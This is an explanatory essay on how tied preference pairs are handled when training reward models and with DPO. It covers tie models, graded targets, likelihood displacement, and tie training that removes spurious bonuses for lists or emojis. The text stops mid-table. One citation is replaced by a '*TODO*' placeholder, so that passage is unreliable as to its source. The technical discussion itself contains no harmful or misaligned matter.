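Most developers drop ties. Meta did so for Llama 3, and *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar practice for Qwen2. Qwen2's developers sampled several answers to each prompt and paired the ones that a reward model scored highest and lowest, which leaves few close pairs. Dropping ties is simple, but the training data then contains no direct evidence that equally good answers deserve equal scores.

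The simplest way to keep a tie is to give each answer a target of 0.5. If d is the reward margin between A and B, the loss becomes

loss = −½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d),

which is smallest when d is zero. Suppose the reward model has learned a bonus of 0.85 for a bulleted list and now meets the bicycle pair. It predicts that the list wins 70% of the time. The slope of the loss is σ(d) − 0.5, or 0.20, so training lowers the list's score and raises the prose answer's until they meet. Under forced choice, the same pair would have pushed the margin up by 0.30 if the rater clicked the list and down by 0.70 if she clicked the prose. Half a win for each answer has the same effect as the average of those two labels, without the luck of which one the rater happened to supply.

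### Models with a third outcome

Two extensions of the Bradley–Terry model add a tie as a third outcome. Write a for e^(r_A) and b for e^(r_B), where r_A and r_B are the two scores. The Bradley–Terry model gives A a chance of a/(a + b). Rao and Kupper (1967) proposed

P(A wins) = a / (a + θb) and P(tie) = (θ² − 1)ab / [(a + θb)(b + θa)],

and Davidson (1970) proposed

P(A wins) = a / (a + b + ν√(ab)) and P(tie) = ν√(ab) / (a + b + ν√(ab)).

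The tie parameter, θ or ν, controls how readily raters declare a tie. With θ = 1 or ν = 0 there are no ties and both models reduce to Bradley–Terry. At equal scores, a and b are the same and cancel. With θ = 2, the Rao–Kupper model then gives each answer a 1/(1 + 2) chance of winning and a tie a 3/9 chance, so each outcome has a probability of one third. Davidson's model with ν = 1 also gives each outcome one third. (Some papers, including Chen and colleagues', write 2ν where this formula has ν, so their ν = 1 makes half of all equal pairs ties.)

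As Chen and colleagues explain, Rao and Kupper assumed that judges cannot perceive a difference below some threshold. On the score scale, that threshold is ln θ. Davidson wanted the ratio of A's wins to B's wins to stay at a/b however many ties there are. The two models' predictions agree when the scores are equal but diverge as the score difference grows.

| Margin in favour of A | Model | A wins | Tie | B wins |
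|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | Rao–Kupper, θ = 2 | 79% | 15% | 6% |
| 2 | Davidson, ν = 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |

Developers who drop ties may exaggerate the reward model's margins, depending on how raters behave. If raters follow Davidson's model, the remaining votes split exactly as Bradley–Terry predicts, and the reward model recovers the margin of 2. If they follow Rao and Kupper's, A wins 93% of the remaining votes, and the reward model learns a margin of 2.5.

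A tie label pulls the scores together in both models. For Rao–Kupper, the slope of the loss on a tie is

σ(d + ln θ) − σ(ln θ − d),

which is zero when the scores are equal, positive when A is ahead and negative when B is. At a margin of 0.85 it is 0.36 with θ = 2. Davidson's model with ν = 1 pulls more gently, at 0.14. Rao–Kupper also pushes harder on wins, because a reported winner must have cleared the threshold. At equal scores, a win moves the margin with a force of 0.67 instead of 0.5. That is a drawback if raters rarely admit to ties, since the model takes their guesses for confident choices.

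In practice, keeping ties seems to matter more than which of these methods the developer chooses. In the earlier example, 30% of the pairs are ties, raters call 30% of those equal, and lists win 70% of the rest. The methods put scores on different scales, so the comparison here uses the bonus for a list as a share of the weight given to the quality gap in the strict pairs. That share is 19% with forced choice, 17% when the reported ties are dropped, and 13% when they count as half wins. With tie parameters fitted to the data, Rao–Kupper gives 12% and Davidson 13%. None of the methods removes most of the bonus, because most of the ties are still recorded as wins.

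### Do forced ties distort the margins?

Liu, Ge and Zhu argue that forcing raters to choose makes reward models underestimate how much better one answer is than another. They assume that raters follow the Rao–Kupper model and toss a coin when they would have declared a tie, so A's chance of winning becomes P(A wins) + ½P(tie). A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices learns the margin

d_fitted = d + ln[ (2θ + (1 + θ²)e^(−d)) / (1 + θ² + 2θe^(−d)) ].

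The added term always has the opposite sign to d, so every margin shrinks. With θ = 5, where two thirds of pairs of equally good answers are ties, a margin of 1 becomes 0.58 and a margin of 2 becomes 1.30. The reduction never exceeds 0.96 at this setting, so it matters most for small margins.

The derivation is correct, but the "true" margin is defined by the Rao–Kupper model and can't be observed. A different model of ties gives a different amount of shrinkage. Under Rao–Kupper with θ = 2, forcing annotators to choose when answers tie shrinks a margin of 2 to 1.83. Under Davidson's model with ν = 1, which has the same share of ties at equal scores, it shrinks the margin to 1.31. In both models the better answer still gets the higher score. The shrinkage affects how strongly policy training favours slightly better answers, although a developer can offset part of it by lowering β.

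To correct the shrinkage, the three researchers take the reward model's current margin, solve for the larger margin that would shrink to it, and put that larger margin into the loss. As written, this seems to work backwards, because training adjusts the margin in the loss until it matches the raters' choices. Suppose the true margin is 2 and θ = 5, so that the choices match a margin of 1.30. If the loss contains the enlarged margin, that margin settles at 1.30 and the model's own margin at 0.78. To recover 2, the loss would have to contain a shrunken version of the model's margin instead.

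The reported results are still positive. On Anthropic's data, the correction raised the test accuracy of Pythia-160M, a very small language model trained with DPO, from 53.3% to 60.4% at θ = 5. But neither version of the correction changes which answer should score higher, so the gain probably came from how the altered loss affected a short training run. The starting accuracy was also barely above chance. With the larger Pythia-2.8B, the corrected version beat ordinary DPO in 55.8% of decided comparisons with Llama 3 70B as the judge and 53.7% with Qwen2 72B.

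In a second experiment, Liu, Ge and Zhu had the same two judges label which of Anthropic's pairs were explicit ties, with two equally good answers. Llama labeled 847 of more than 160,000 pairs as ties (about 0.5%) and Qwen labeled 3,553 (about 2%), far below the 20% rate among Dsouza and Kovatchev's annotators. The researchers then trained Pythia-2.8B on mixtures with different shares of these ties, once with ordinary DPO and once with a Rao–Kupper version. The tie-aware version's win rate rose with the share of ties and was clearly above 50% when every pair was a tie.

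Every DPO margin starts at zero, where a tie label produces no gradient, so a model trained only on ties should never change. That last result therefore in effect compares the starting model with a model trained on arbitrary winners. It is good evidence that forced labels on ties can make a model worse, but it doesn't show that the other model learned anything from the tie labels.

This argument assumes that raters break ties by a coin toss. If they instead choose the list in 70% of ties, the ½ in the formula becomes 0.7 for the answer with the list. With θ = 5, lists then win 63% of the comparisons between equal answers, and the reward model gives them a bonus of 0.55. Even a correction that worked as intended would enlarge this bonus to 0.94, as if it were a shrunken difference in quality. Developers should check how raters break ties before trying to undo the shrinkage.

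### Graded targets

A target doesn't have to be 0, 0.5 or 1. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, use the loss

loss = −z log σ(d) − (1 − z) log σ(−d),

where z is the target for A. A verdict of "slightly better" might get z = 0.75. The loss is then smallest at σ(d) = 0.75, a margin of 1.10, whereas a target of 1 keeps pushing the margin up without limit. To give the number a meaning, they suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the answer.

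Their main assumption is that the average label for a pair equals the share of people who prefer A, whichever scale the raters use. Under this assumption, a finer scale leads to the same scores as forced choice with unlimited data, and reduces noise with limited data. To test this, they trained two small reward models on a public dataset of about 77,000 pairs, using simulated labels instead of new human ones. A much larger reward model supplied a probability for each pair. They softened these probabilities to look more like human opinion, then drew the labels from them. The table gives the average accuracy over five runs on RewardBench, a test set from other sources.

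| Simulated labels | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Winner only | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three grades, including a tie | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five grades | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| The exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding the tie. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the differences were under one percentage point. The simulated raters were also unusually good at using the tie option. If 80% of people prefer A, a simulated forced choice picks B 20% of the time, but the three-grade rater picks "A" 60% of the time, "tie" 40%, and never "B". Real raters with an "equal" button still sometimes choose the worse answer, and many hardly use the button, so the benefit with human labels is probably smaller.

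A second experiment held the number of pairs at 32,768 and varied the share of ties, each with a target of 0.5. Accuracy on RewardBench changed little between no ties and 75% ties, staying between 75% and 78% for the Llama model and between 82% and 85% for the Gemma model. With only ties, both models failed, since giving every answer the same score satisfies every label. Ties had a much larger effect on overconfidence. When a quarter of the pairs were ties, the Gemma model's loss against the larger model's probabilities fell from 6.48 to 0.60, and the Llama model's from 1.04 to 0.33. The experiment doesn't directly measure the effect of dropping ties, because the ties replaced strict pairs. Measuring that would require training on the same strict pairs with and without the ties.

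Liu, Pan and colleagues consider third-outcome models unnecessarily complicated for this purpose. They argue that a reward model only has to score answers, not predict how often raters will declare a tie. The tie parameter needs tuning, and a five-grade version would need more such parameters. The list example supports their view, since half wins did about as well there as either third-outcome model.

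But their assumption does not remove the effect of a shared liking for lists. If 70% of people choose the list when two answers are equally good, the correct average label is 0.70, and the reward model is right to learn a bonus for lists. Adding an "equal" button breaks the assumption here. If raters mark 30% of the ties as equal, the average label falls from 0.70 to 0.64. The developer should welcome this change, because the goal is to reward quality, not to predict every preference.

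Graded targets can also use the guesses of raters who press "equal" and then say which answer they would pick. If the guessed answer gets a target of 0.6 and raters guess the list on 70% of true ties, the average target for the list is 0.54 and the bonus is 0.16, much smaller than 0.85. At β = 0.1, the best policy would still raise the share of lists from 20% to about 55%.

### Ties in DPO

DPO can use any of these losses because it defines a reward margin for each pair. Chen and colleagues built one version from the Rao–Kupper model and one from Davidson's, setting the tie parameters so that two equally good answers would tie half the time. They tested both versions on translation and summarisation. For translation, they had a seven-billion-parameter model write 32 English translations of each Chinese sentence, then scored these against a human translation with an automatic metric. The best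 and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tie. This produced about 16,000 pairs of each kind, and a smaller French–English dataset had about 800 of each. For summarisation, they treated the pair with the smallest DPO margin for each prompt as the tie.

Ordinary DPO did worse on all three tasks when its training data included the ties, each labeled with a winner. Both tie-aware versions trained on the same ties and performed about as well as ordinary DPO trained only on clear pairs, and their policies stayed closer to the reference model. A tie label trains the policy to keep the reference model's odds between the two answers, so it makes sense that many such labels keep the policy close to that model.

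The models' scores on unseen ties are more relevant to incidental features. A model trained only on clear pairs with β = 0.1 gave tied translations margins that averaged 0.7, with a standard deviation of 13.2. For most ties, it gave one translation a near-certain probability of being preferred, sometimes the one with the higher metric score and sometimes the other. With ties in the training data, the standard deviation fell to 4.8 for ordinary DPO, 2.0 for the Davidson version and 1.3 for the Rao–Kupper version. Dropping every tie can leave a model with strong preferences between equally good answers, even though it was never trained on a forced label for a tie.

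These ties came from automatic scores, and two translations with equal scores may differ in ways the metric misses. Chen and colleagues say they knew of no substantial dataset with human tie labels. *TODO*, which also adapts DPO to the Rao–Kupper model, used human tie labels from Chatbot Arena. It trained Mistral 7B on 20,000 pairs, 17% of which visitors had called ties, and tested it on 1,500 other pairs. The tie-aware version chose the winner in 78.5% of the test pairs and ordinary DPO in 76.3%. When the training data had no ties, ordinary DPO was slightly ahead, at 77.5% to 76.8%. Each figure has a standard error of about one percentage point, so the evidence for a benefit is weak.

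More ties did not always help. With UltraFeedback, the tie-aware Mistral scored best on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, when its training data had no ties. Its score out of ten fell from 6.74 to 6.24 as ties rose to 30% of the pairs. Llama 3 8B did best with 20% ties. Performance was stable for values of ln θ from 0.1 to 0.5, where θ is the tie parameter, but at 1.2 training failed to converge in three of four datasets.

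The conference version of *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds experiments in which the tie-aware versions outperformed ordinary DPO on translation and mathematical reasoning. According to Chen's slides, the new ties were of two kinds. In maths, a tie was a random pair of attempts at a problem that a model had solved correctly in all eight attempts. These are true ties when judged by the final answer, however much the reasoning varies. In translation, a tie was a pair whose ranking depended on the metric. Such a pair may be hard to compare, like a short bicycle answer and a more complete page-long one, in which case equal scores are harder to justify.

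### When the two answers are nearly the same

DPO has a further problem with similar answers. Its loss depends only on the margin between winner and loser, so the loss can fall while both answers become less likely. Suppose training makes the winner ten times less likely and the loser a thousand times less likely. With β = 0.1, the margin rises from 0 to 0.46 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.49. The lost probability has to go to other answers, which may be worse. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found large falls in the likelihood of both winners and losers after DPO, on both training and test data.

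Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and attribute it partly to how language models represent answers. Similar answers have similar internal vectors, so a change that makes the loser less likely tends to make the winner less likely too. In their simplest experiments, they trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. Some shifts were harmless. After training to prefer "Yes" to "No", Llama 3 8B became much less likely to answer "Yes", but more likely to answer with variants such as "yes".

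*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) suggests interference between training pairs as another cause of displacement. In its experiments, one training step on a single pair made the winner more likely, as intended, along with answers of similar meaning. With many pairs, the steps interfered with each other. This interference may well make displacement worse, but the one-prompt experiments show that displacement can happen without it.

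The effect can be serious in realistic training. When Razin and colleagues used DPO to teach Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. They could prevent this by removing the pairs whose two answers were most similar. To score each pair's similarity, they sum the model's internal vectors for each answer, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the winner's sum. Filtering by this score worked better than the common remedy of adding a loss term that directly rewards giving the winner a high probability.

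A filter that removes pairs of similar answers doesn't reliably remove ties. Two answers that differ in a single word may give opposite advice about the brakes, and the filter would remove that pair even though a developer would want to keep it. It may also leave in the bulleted and prose answers about the bicycle, which are equally good but look different. For pairs that are both similar and equally good, a tie label is a milder alternative to removal. Its gradient is zero while the margin is zero, so training doesn't start by pushing down the answer that would have been labeled the loser. The label still controls only the difference between the answers, so training on other pairs can make both less likely.

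### Choosing between the options

If several raters agree that a pair is a tie, or if someone wrote it to be one, counting it as half a win for each answer is the best default. This method needs no tie parameter and has about the same effect on an unwanted bonus as the more complicated models. The developer also needs enough strict pairs, since a reward model can't learn what quality is from ties alone.

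A third-outcome model is worth the extra work when the developer wants to predict ties, or when the data come from projects whose raters differ in how readily they declare ties. Fitting a separate tie parameter for each project would keep one team's readiness to declare ties from being mistaken for a smaller difference in quality between the answers. Graded targets suit pairs with several votes, where a three–two split can become a target of 0.6 instead of a win. They also suit slight preferences if other raters tend to share them.

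Dropping a tied pair is better than giving it a target of 0.5 when "equal" might mean that the rater couldn't compare the answers or didn't read them. With DPO, dropping pairs of near-identical answers is also a reasonable precaution when they have a recorded winner and no reliable tie label.

Dropping ties loses the most information when the pairs are near-ties. Suppose raters choose the clearer of two similar explanations 60% of the time. One label is very weak evidence of that preference, but about 190 labels give an 80% chance of detecting it. A developer who drops 3,000 such pairs could lose the only evidence in the dataset that small improvements in clarity matter, because raters decided the strict pairs on larger differences. Counting each near-tie as half a win for each answer would also lose that evidence, and would teach the model that clarity makes no difference. The loss may be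 acceptable if placebo pairs show that raters share a preference for lists or length, because that preference could then explain the 60%.

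## Training on tied pairs with balanced labels

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues made a reward model prefer lists by adding a few hundred tied pairs in which the list always won. The same pairs could have removed such a preference if the list had been labeled the winner in only half of them.

Suppose a reward model already gives lists a bonus of 0.85. If raters choose the list in 70% of ties, the pushes from their labels cancel and the bonus stays where it is. If the developer replaces their labels so that each answer wins half of the time, the bonus falls, because a win for the prose, which the model doesn't expect, pushes harder than a win for the list. It keeps falling until the reward margin m reaches zero, where the average loss on the pair,

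loss = −½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)],

is lowest. The loss is 0.69 at a margin of zero, 0.78 at 0.85 and 1.55 at 3, whichever answer is ahead.

Training on tied pairs with balanced labels gives the loss that counts a tie as half a win for each answer, without any change to the training software. A developer can enter each tied pair twice, once with each answer as the winner, or enter it once and toss a coin for the winner. Coin tosses add some noise, since the list could easily win anywhere from 40 to 60 of 100 ties. Entering each pair twice is therefore safer when ties are few.

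Balanced labels work best when they replace the raters' labels. Suppose raters chose the list in 70% of 3,000 ties. Relabelling those ties with balanced labels removes their contribution to the bonus. If the developer keeps the old labels and adds 3,000 new ties with balanced labels, lists still win 60% of the ties, which corresponds to a bonus of 0.41. Adding 9,000 instead would lower the share to 55% and the bonus to 0.20.

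### How an incidental feature gains weight without biased raters

A reward model can learn a bonus for lists even if raters care only about quality. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya and colleagues study this case for models whose score is a weighted sum of features, some of which determine quality while the rest are incidental. They find that an incidental feature can gain weight either because winners have more of it than losers on average or because it is correlated with quality.

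The case of one quality feature and one incidental feature shows how these combine. For each pair, let c be the winner's quality minus the loser's, let s be the same difference in the incidental feature, and let E be the average over all pairs. As long as margins are small, the weight on the incidental feature is approximately

w = 2 · ( E[c²]·E[s] − E[cs]·E[c] ) / ( E[c²]·E[s²] − E[cs]² ).

Suppose E[c²] and E[s²] are both 1, E[c] is 0.4 and E[cs] is 0.5. If E[s] is 0.3, the incidental feature gets a weight of 0.27 and quality gets 0.67.

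Under the theorem, either a mean difference or a correlation "generically" produces a nonzero weight. The important exceptions occur when the two terms in the numerator cancel. In the example, they cancel if E[s] is 0.2. They also cancel if raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and depend only on quality features that the reward model can measure. In that case, with enough data, the model will give lists no weight, however often they accompany better answers.

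Real data rarely meet that condition. A shared preference for lists in ties raises E[s] by more than quality can explain. The reward model may also be poor at measuring quality. If it can't distinguish good advice about brakes from bad, and careful writers tend to use lists, a list is evidence that the advice is good, and using that evidence makes the model more accurate on the training data.

The problem arises when lists stop going with good advice. Moya and colleagues divide a model's error in later use into two parts. One comes from having too few examples and shrinks as the dataset grows. The other comes from changes in how incidental features relate to quality, and more data of the same kind doesn't reduce it. In a simulation with up to 50,000 pairs, they reversed the correlation after training, and accuracy stayed slightly below chance regardless of how many pairs the model had learned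 from. Policy training can itself cause such a change, because a policy that adds bullets to weak answers breaks the link between bullets and quality.

### How much weight the ties remove

Suppose a share α of the training pairs are strict and the remaining 1 − α are ties with balanced labels. The ties have identical quality and differ only in incidental features. Let λ₀ be the average squared difference in an incidental feature among the strict pairs, and σ² the same average among the ties. (This σ² has nothing to do with the logistic function.) If these averages are the same for every incidental feature and the features vary independently of one another, the weights shrink to at most

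αλ₀ / (αλ₀ + (1 − α)σ²)

of their size without ties.

In the formula's simplest case, the incidental feature is unrelated to quality. The strict pairs then push the feature's weight away from zero in proportion to α. Both strict and tied pairs limit how far the weight moves, in proportion to how much the feature varies in them. Ties with balanced labels don't contribute to the push, so adding them keeps the weight closer to zero.

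For a feature that an answer either has or lacks, such as a bulleted list, λ₀ is the share of strict pairs in which only one answer has it. If that share is 20% and only one answer in every tied pair has a list, σ²/λ₀ is 5.

| Share of ties | Weight left if σ²/λ₀ = 1 | Weight left if σ²/λ₀ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.17 |

A developer with room for only a few ties should therefore choose pairs that differ as much as possible in incidental features.

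The guarantee is weaker when there are several incidental features. In the small-margin approximation, a single feature's weight always shrinks, but with several features the theorem needs an extra condition that rules out ties which strengthen the pull towards them. The ties must also vary the features separately. If the bulleted answer is always the longer one, a reward model can give both answers in every tie the same score by giving lists a bonus and length a matching penalty. Ties can still remove the weight of a feature nobody has thought of, provided the tied answers happen to differ in it.

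With DPO, balanced ties can stop preference training from making lists more common, but they can't remove any habit of writing lists that the model already had, because they only keep the odds of a list where they were before DPO.

### Experiments with tie training

Moya and colleagues first tested models that fit the theory exactly, with five quality features and five incidental ones. The weights on the incidental features shrank as the formula predicts. Correlations with the incidental features had also distorted the quality weights. Training on enough ties moved these weights about 80% closer to the values they would have had if the model had never seen the incidental features.

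They then passed similar features through a fixed random network, so that a neural reward model received only a mixture of the two kinds. Without ties, this model ranked about 25% of pairs correctly when the correlations were reversed. This is worse than guessing, because the model relied on features that now predicted the wrong answer. Increasing the data from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs didn't help. When ties made up 25% of the data, accuracy rose to about 70%, but only with the larger datasets.

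In the third experiment, a language model, Llama 3.2 1B, had to choose the better of two hotels for a user. Price, distance, star rating and useful amenities determined the right answer. Seven other details were irrelevant: street number, floor, building age, year of renovation, chain tier, lobby size and number of employees. In the 5,000 strict training pairs, the better hotel nearly always had the more attractive irrelevant details. The researchers trained the model with DPO, either on these pairs alone or with ties added to make up 30% of the data. Each "informative" tie paired two almost equally good hotels, one with the most attractive irrelevant details and the other with the least attractive, and a coin toss decided which was labeled the winner.

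| Training data | Same correlations as in training | No correlation | Reversed correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict pairs only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With uninformative ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| With informative ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

The uninformative ties also had random labels, but the slightly better hotel had the slightly better details, so the two hotels looked similar. Both sets of ties were the same size, so extra training can't explain the ten-point difference between them on the reversed test.

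Oddly, with informative ties, the model did about four points better when the correlations were reversed than when there were none. If it still relied on the seven details, in either direction, its score without correlations should have fallen between its scores with the original and reversed correlations. The test sets probably differ in some other way.

A small share of ties produced much of the gain in accuracy on the reversed test. In a separate series with five runs per setting, accuracy rose from 64.1% with no ties to about 75.5% when ties made up 10% of the data, and to 86.4% when they made up half.

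### Selecting the most useful ties

In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues ask which ties to use when a developer can't train on all of them. Training pushes a tie's margin m towards zero with a strength proportional to tanh(m/2), which rises from 0 and levels off at 1. A tie therefore has no effect if the model already scores its two answers equally, and a margin of 3 is pushed about 18 times as strongly as a margin of 0.1.

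They compare two ways of ranking ties. The first ranks them by estimated *influence*, which is how much training on a tie would reduce the model's overall reliance on incidental features. Some ties have negative influence because the rest of the model adjusts in ways that increase this reliance. Estimating influence requires computing every tie's gradient and approximating how strongly the other training data would counteract a change.

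The second method picks the ties with the largest margins, regardless of which answer is ahead. It needs only the scores from a model trained on the strict pairs. The researchers prove that no other ranking based on margins alone does better on average, provided that the ties' feature differences are normally distributed and vary in the same pattern as those in the training pairs. The proof covers only small amounts of tie training.

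In the simplest simulation, 100 ties with large margins raised accuracy as much as about 300 random ones. For language models, the researchers built a new hotel task and an emoji task. The emoji task used pairs of one safe and one unsafe answer from a public dataset. The safe answer always won, and in training it usually contained more small blue diamonds. Each tie compared a safe answer with a copy that had no diamonds. The table shows accuracy when the correlations were reversed.

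| Task and model | 500 random ties | 500 ties with the largest margins | All 2,000 ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels, Llama 3.2 1B | 74.6% | 92.1% | 95.3% |
| Emojis, Llama 3.2 1B | 59.3% | 68.4% | 75.5% |
| Hotels, Qwen3 4B | 27.2% | 62.6% | about 82% |
| Emojis, Qwen3 4B | 63.4% | 71.1% | about 80% |

The Llama figures are averages over three runs, but the Qwen figures come from one. With Llama, 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones on hotels, and 500 did better than 750 on emojis. The influence ranking, which takes more compute, was about as good as the margin ranking on hotels and worse on emojis.

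Removing reliance on diamonds lowered accuracy on emoji pairs where the old correlation still held. Using all 2,000 ties reduced Llama's accuracy on emoji pairs like those in training from 96.1% to 92.6%, but did not reduce accuracy on hotels.

The researchers trained each of these models from the start on the strict pairs and the ties together. Continuing to train an existing model, which developers might prefer, was less effective with many ties. With all 2,000 hotel ties, the continued model reached only 80.2% on the reversed test. Its average squared margin on unseen ties was 32.8, higher than the 27.4 before any tie training, while retraining from the start reduced it to 0.5. Accuracy can improve while the model still gives equally good answers very different scores.

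Selection saves training time, but the developer still has to create and score the whole pool. It could also do harm if some pairs aren't really ties. A model may give a large margin to a supposed tie because one answer is better, and ranking by margin moves such mistakes to the top of the list. The experiments avoid this problem because the researchers changed only details they had defined as irrelevant. With natural answers, a developer should rank the candidates, then have people check the selected ones with particular care.

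### Earlier methods with neutral and counterfactual pairs

Two teams with members from Google DeepMind had already used artificial ties to train reward models. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) paired prompts with answers written for other prompts. An answer written for the prompt counts as better than one written for a different prompt, and two answers written for other prompts count as a tie. For example, a pancake recipe and tax advice would be equally useless answers to the bicycle question, whatever their layout. The method needs no list of incidental features and no new labels.

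They generated many more pairs from an initial 700,000 and kept those on which an ordinary reward model was off by at least 20 percentage points. For a tie, this means the model gave one answer at least a 70% chance of winning, so the filter resembles selection by margin. The new reward model's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%, but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on the reasoning section. A policy trained with it wrote answers that were 29% shorter on average, and its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 33.5% to 52.5%.

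The ties seem to have contributed little to this. Without them, the adjusted win rate was 51.7%, the answers were just as short, and the MT-Bench score was slightly higher. Most of the benefit apparently came from the pairs in which an answer to the prompt beats an answer to a different prompt. A reward model also receives the prompt, so it could learn to ignore layout in irrelevant answers and still reward lists in relevant ones.

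Moya and colleagues note that their theory doesn't cover these ties, because a pancake recipe and tax advice differ in content as well as style. Training on these ties can therefore also change the weights on quality.

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) added counterfactual pairs, each made up of an answer and a rewrite of it. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy, and then rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one of them. The researchers label the better version as preferred. But rewriting often changes incidental features too. For example, a more complete answer is usually longer. To stop the reward model from learning to reward length, the researchers also show it the same two answers under an unrelated question and label them a tie.

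With Gemma 2 9B as the base, a version of their reward model that compares two answers directly scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 81.2% for an ordinary model of this type and 82.5% for one trained with the *RRM* method. The ties did help here, as every version trained with them was more robust than the version trained with counterfactual pairs alone. They may have mattered more because the rewritten pairs had introduced new links between length and quality, which the ties could break.

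Srivastava and colleagues also tried ties that keep the original question. For some, the language model paraphrased an answer. For others, it rewrote the losing answer to match the winner's content while keeping the loser's style. These style-preserving rewrites worked best on a test with inputs that were reworded or altered in other ways, while ties with unrelated questions worked best on RewardBench. The researchers warn that rewriting can accidentally change an answer's quality. Nik Khah and Bahreini had the same difficulty when they tried to make stories less predictable without making them worse.

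### Who decides that two answers are equal?

Tie training still requires someone to certify that the answers in a pair are equally good, and in ordinary preference data nobody can observe quality directly.

Moya and colleagues reply that the answers don't have to be exactly equal, as long as their differences in quality are small compared with their differences in incidental features. In a simulation with such near-ties, the weights on incidental features still fell sharply. However, near-ties also make the model somewhat less sensitive to quality. In the simplest version of their model, where incidental features are unrelated to quality, the weight on quality falls by about 4% if 30% of the pairs are near-ties with a tenth of the strict pairs' variation in squared quality differences. It falls by 30% if the supposed ties vary in quality as much as the strict pairs.

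That simulation covers a judge whose errors are unrelated to incidental features. A judge who is swayed by those features is a worse problem, because balanced labels can't remove a preference from the reward model if the judge shares it. Suppose she unconsciously treats a bulleted list as worth one useful tip. She will call a list with four tips equal to prose with five, and training on that pair with balanced labels will teach the reward model to value the list format as much as a tip. When a list and prose contain the same four tips, she will prefer the list, so the pair that could have corrected the model is left out of the ties.

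Tied pairs can still help if the judge is more careful than the original raters. If hasty raters treated a list as worth two tips and the judge treats it as worth half a tip, training on her ties will move the reward model's value for a list from two tips towards half a tip. For this reason, it makes sense to have experts certify ties, and to test the experts on placebo pairs first.

An expert who can examine two answers so closely could also name the better one, which is worth the effort for a near-tie with a real difference. But as the difference gets smaller, the label depends less on quality and more on the expert's own leanings.

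Developers can also write strict pairs in which the better answer lacks the incidental feature, such as correct prose paired with a bulleted list that contains an error. These pairs push harder against a bonus for lists than balanced ties do, but they work only for features that the developer can name. Too many of them would also teach the model to penalise lists, whereas balanced ties stop pushing once the margin is zero.

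Moya and colleagues suggest different ways of making ties depending on what the developer knows. If the incidental feature is known, software can change it directly, for example by deleting emojis. If there are several suspects, such as length and formatting, the developer can vary each one while preserving the content. If nobody knows what to look for, answers to other prompts can serve as rough ties. They concede that their theory doesn't cover how to construct good ties, and that they don't know how unequal the answers can be before the method stops working.

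Even when an edit is perfect, the developer still has to decide what counts as quality. Giving a pair balanced labels means deciding that the difference between its answers should earn no reward. The hotel experiment treats the year of renovation as irrelevant, but many guests would pay more for a recently renovated room. Bullets may be incidental in a short answer about bicycles but useful in a long set of instructions.

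### Small and synthetic tests

The tie-training experiments used language models with one to four billion parameters. The researchers invented the hotels and added the emojis themselves. The hardest tests reversed correlations that had been very strong in training. Moya and colleagues argue that this design lets them know which features are incidental and change them without changing quality, which is rarely possible with natural preference data. They leave tests on natural data and larger models to future work.

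In its hotel and emoji tasks, *Selective Tie Learning* scored trained models only on whether they gave the better of two prepared texts the higher DPO reward. The researchers did not measure whether the models used fewer emojis when writing their own answers. Liu and colleagues did measure the length of their policies' own answers, and the added ties made almost no difference to it.

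## Testing a reward model on equally good answers

Developers usually test a reward model on preference pairs kept out of its training data, and count how often it scores the recorded winner higher. The same raters labelled those pairs, so the labels contain the same tie-breaking.

Half the pairs in the earlier dataset were ties. Lists won 70% of the ties, and the better answer won 95% of the strict pairs. A reward model that ignores lists matches 95% of the strict labels and half of the tied ones, or 72.5% overall. The model with the fitted list bonus of 0.71 also matches 95% of the strict labels, because the bonus is too small to outweigh the difference in quality, but it matches 70% of the tied ones, or 82.5% overall. A developer who chooses between them by accuracy on held-out pairs will therefore choose the model that rewards lists.

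Cleaner labels don't fix this. If experts remove the ties from the test set, both models get 95%, and if they give the ties balanced labels, both get half of those right. Accuracy depends only on which answer has the higher score, but for tied answers the size of the gap between the scores matters.

A reward model can become more accurate while becoming less even-handed. In *BiArbiter* (November 2026), Peng, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model to score answers. Its score on RewardBench, whose pairs are all strict, rose from 86.3% to 89.1%. On a test whose pairs include distracting differences in length, tone and formatting, its score fell from 52.1% to 49.0%, which is no better than guessing, although chance could explain some of that drop. On a test with several correct answers to each prompt, its score fell from 87.2 to 78.8.

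### Prompts with many correct answers

That last test, called Ties, is one of six parts of the benchmark that Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *RewardBench 2*. The researchers wrote its 102 prompts with some help from AI models. One prompt, which asks for a colour of the rainbow, has seven correct answers and unlimited wrong ones.

The Ties score combines two conditions. Every correct answer should score higher than every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers should be larger than the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring correct answers. Malik and colleagues want policy training to push more strongly towards correctness than towards one particular correct answer.

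Here are invented scores from two reward models for six answers to the rainbow prompt.

| Answer | | Model 1 | Model 2 |
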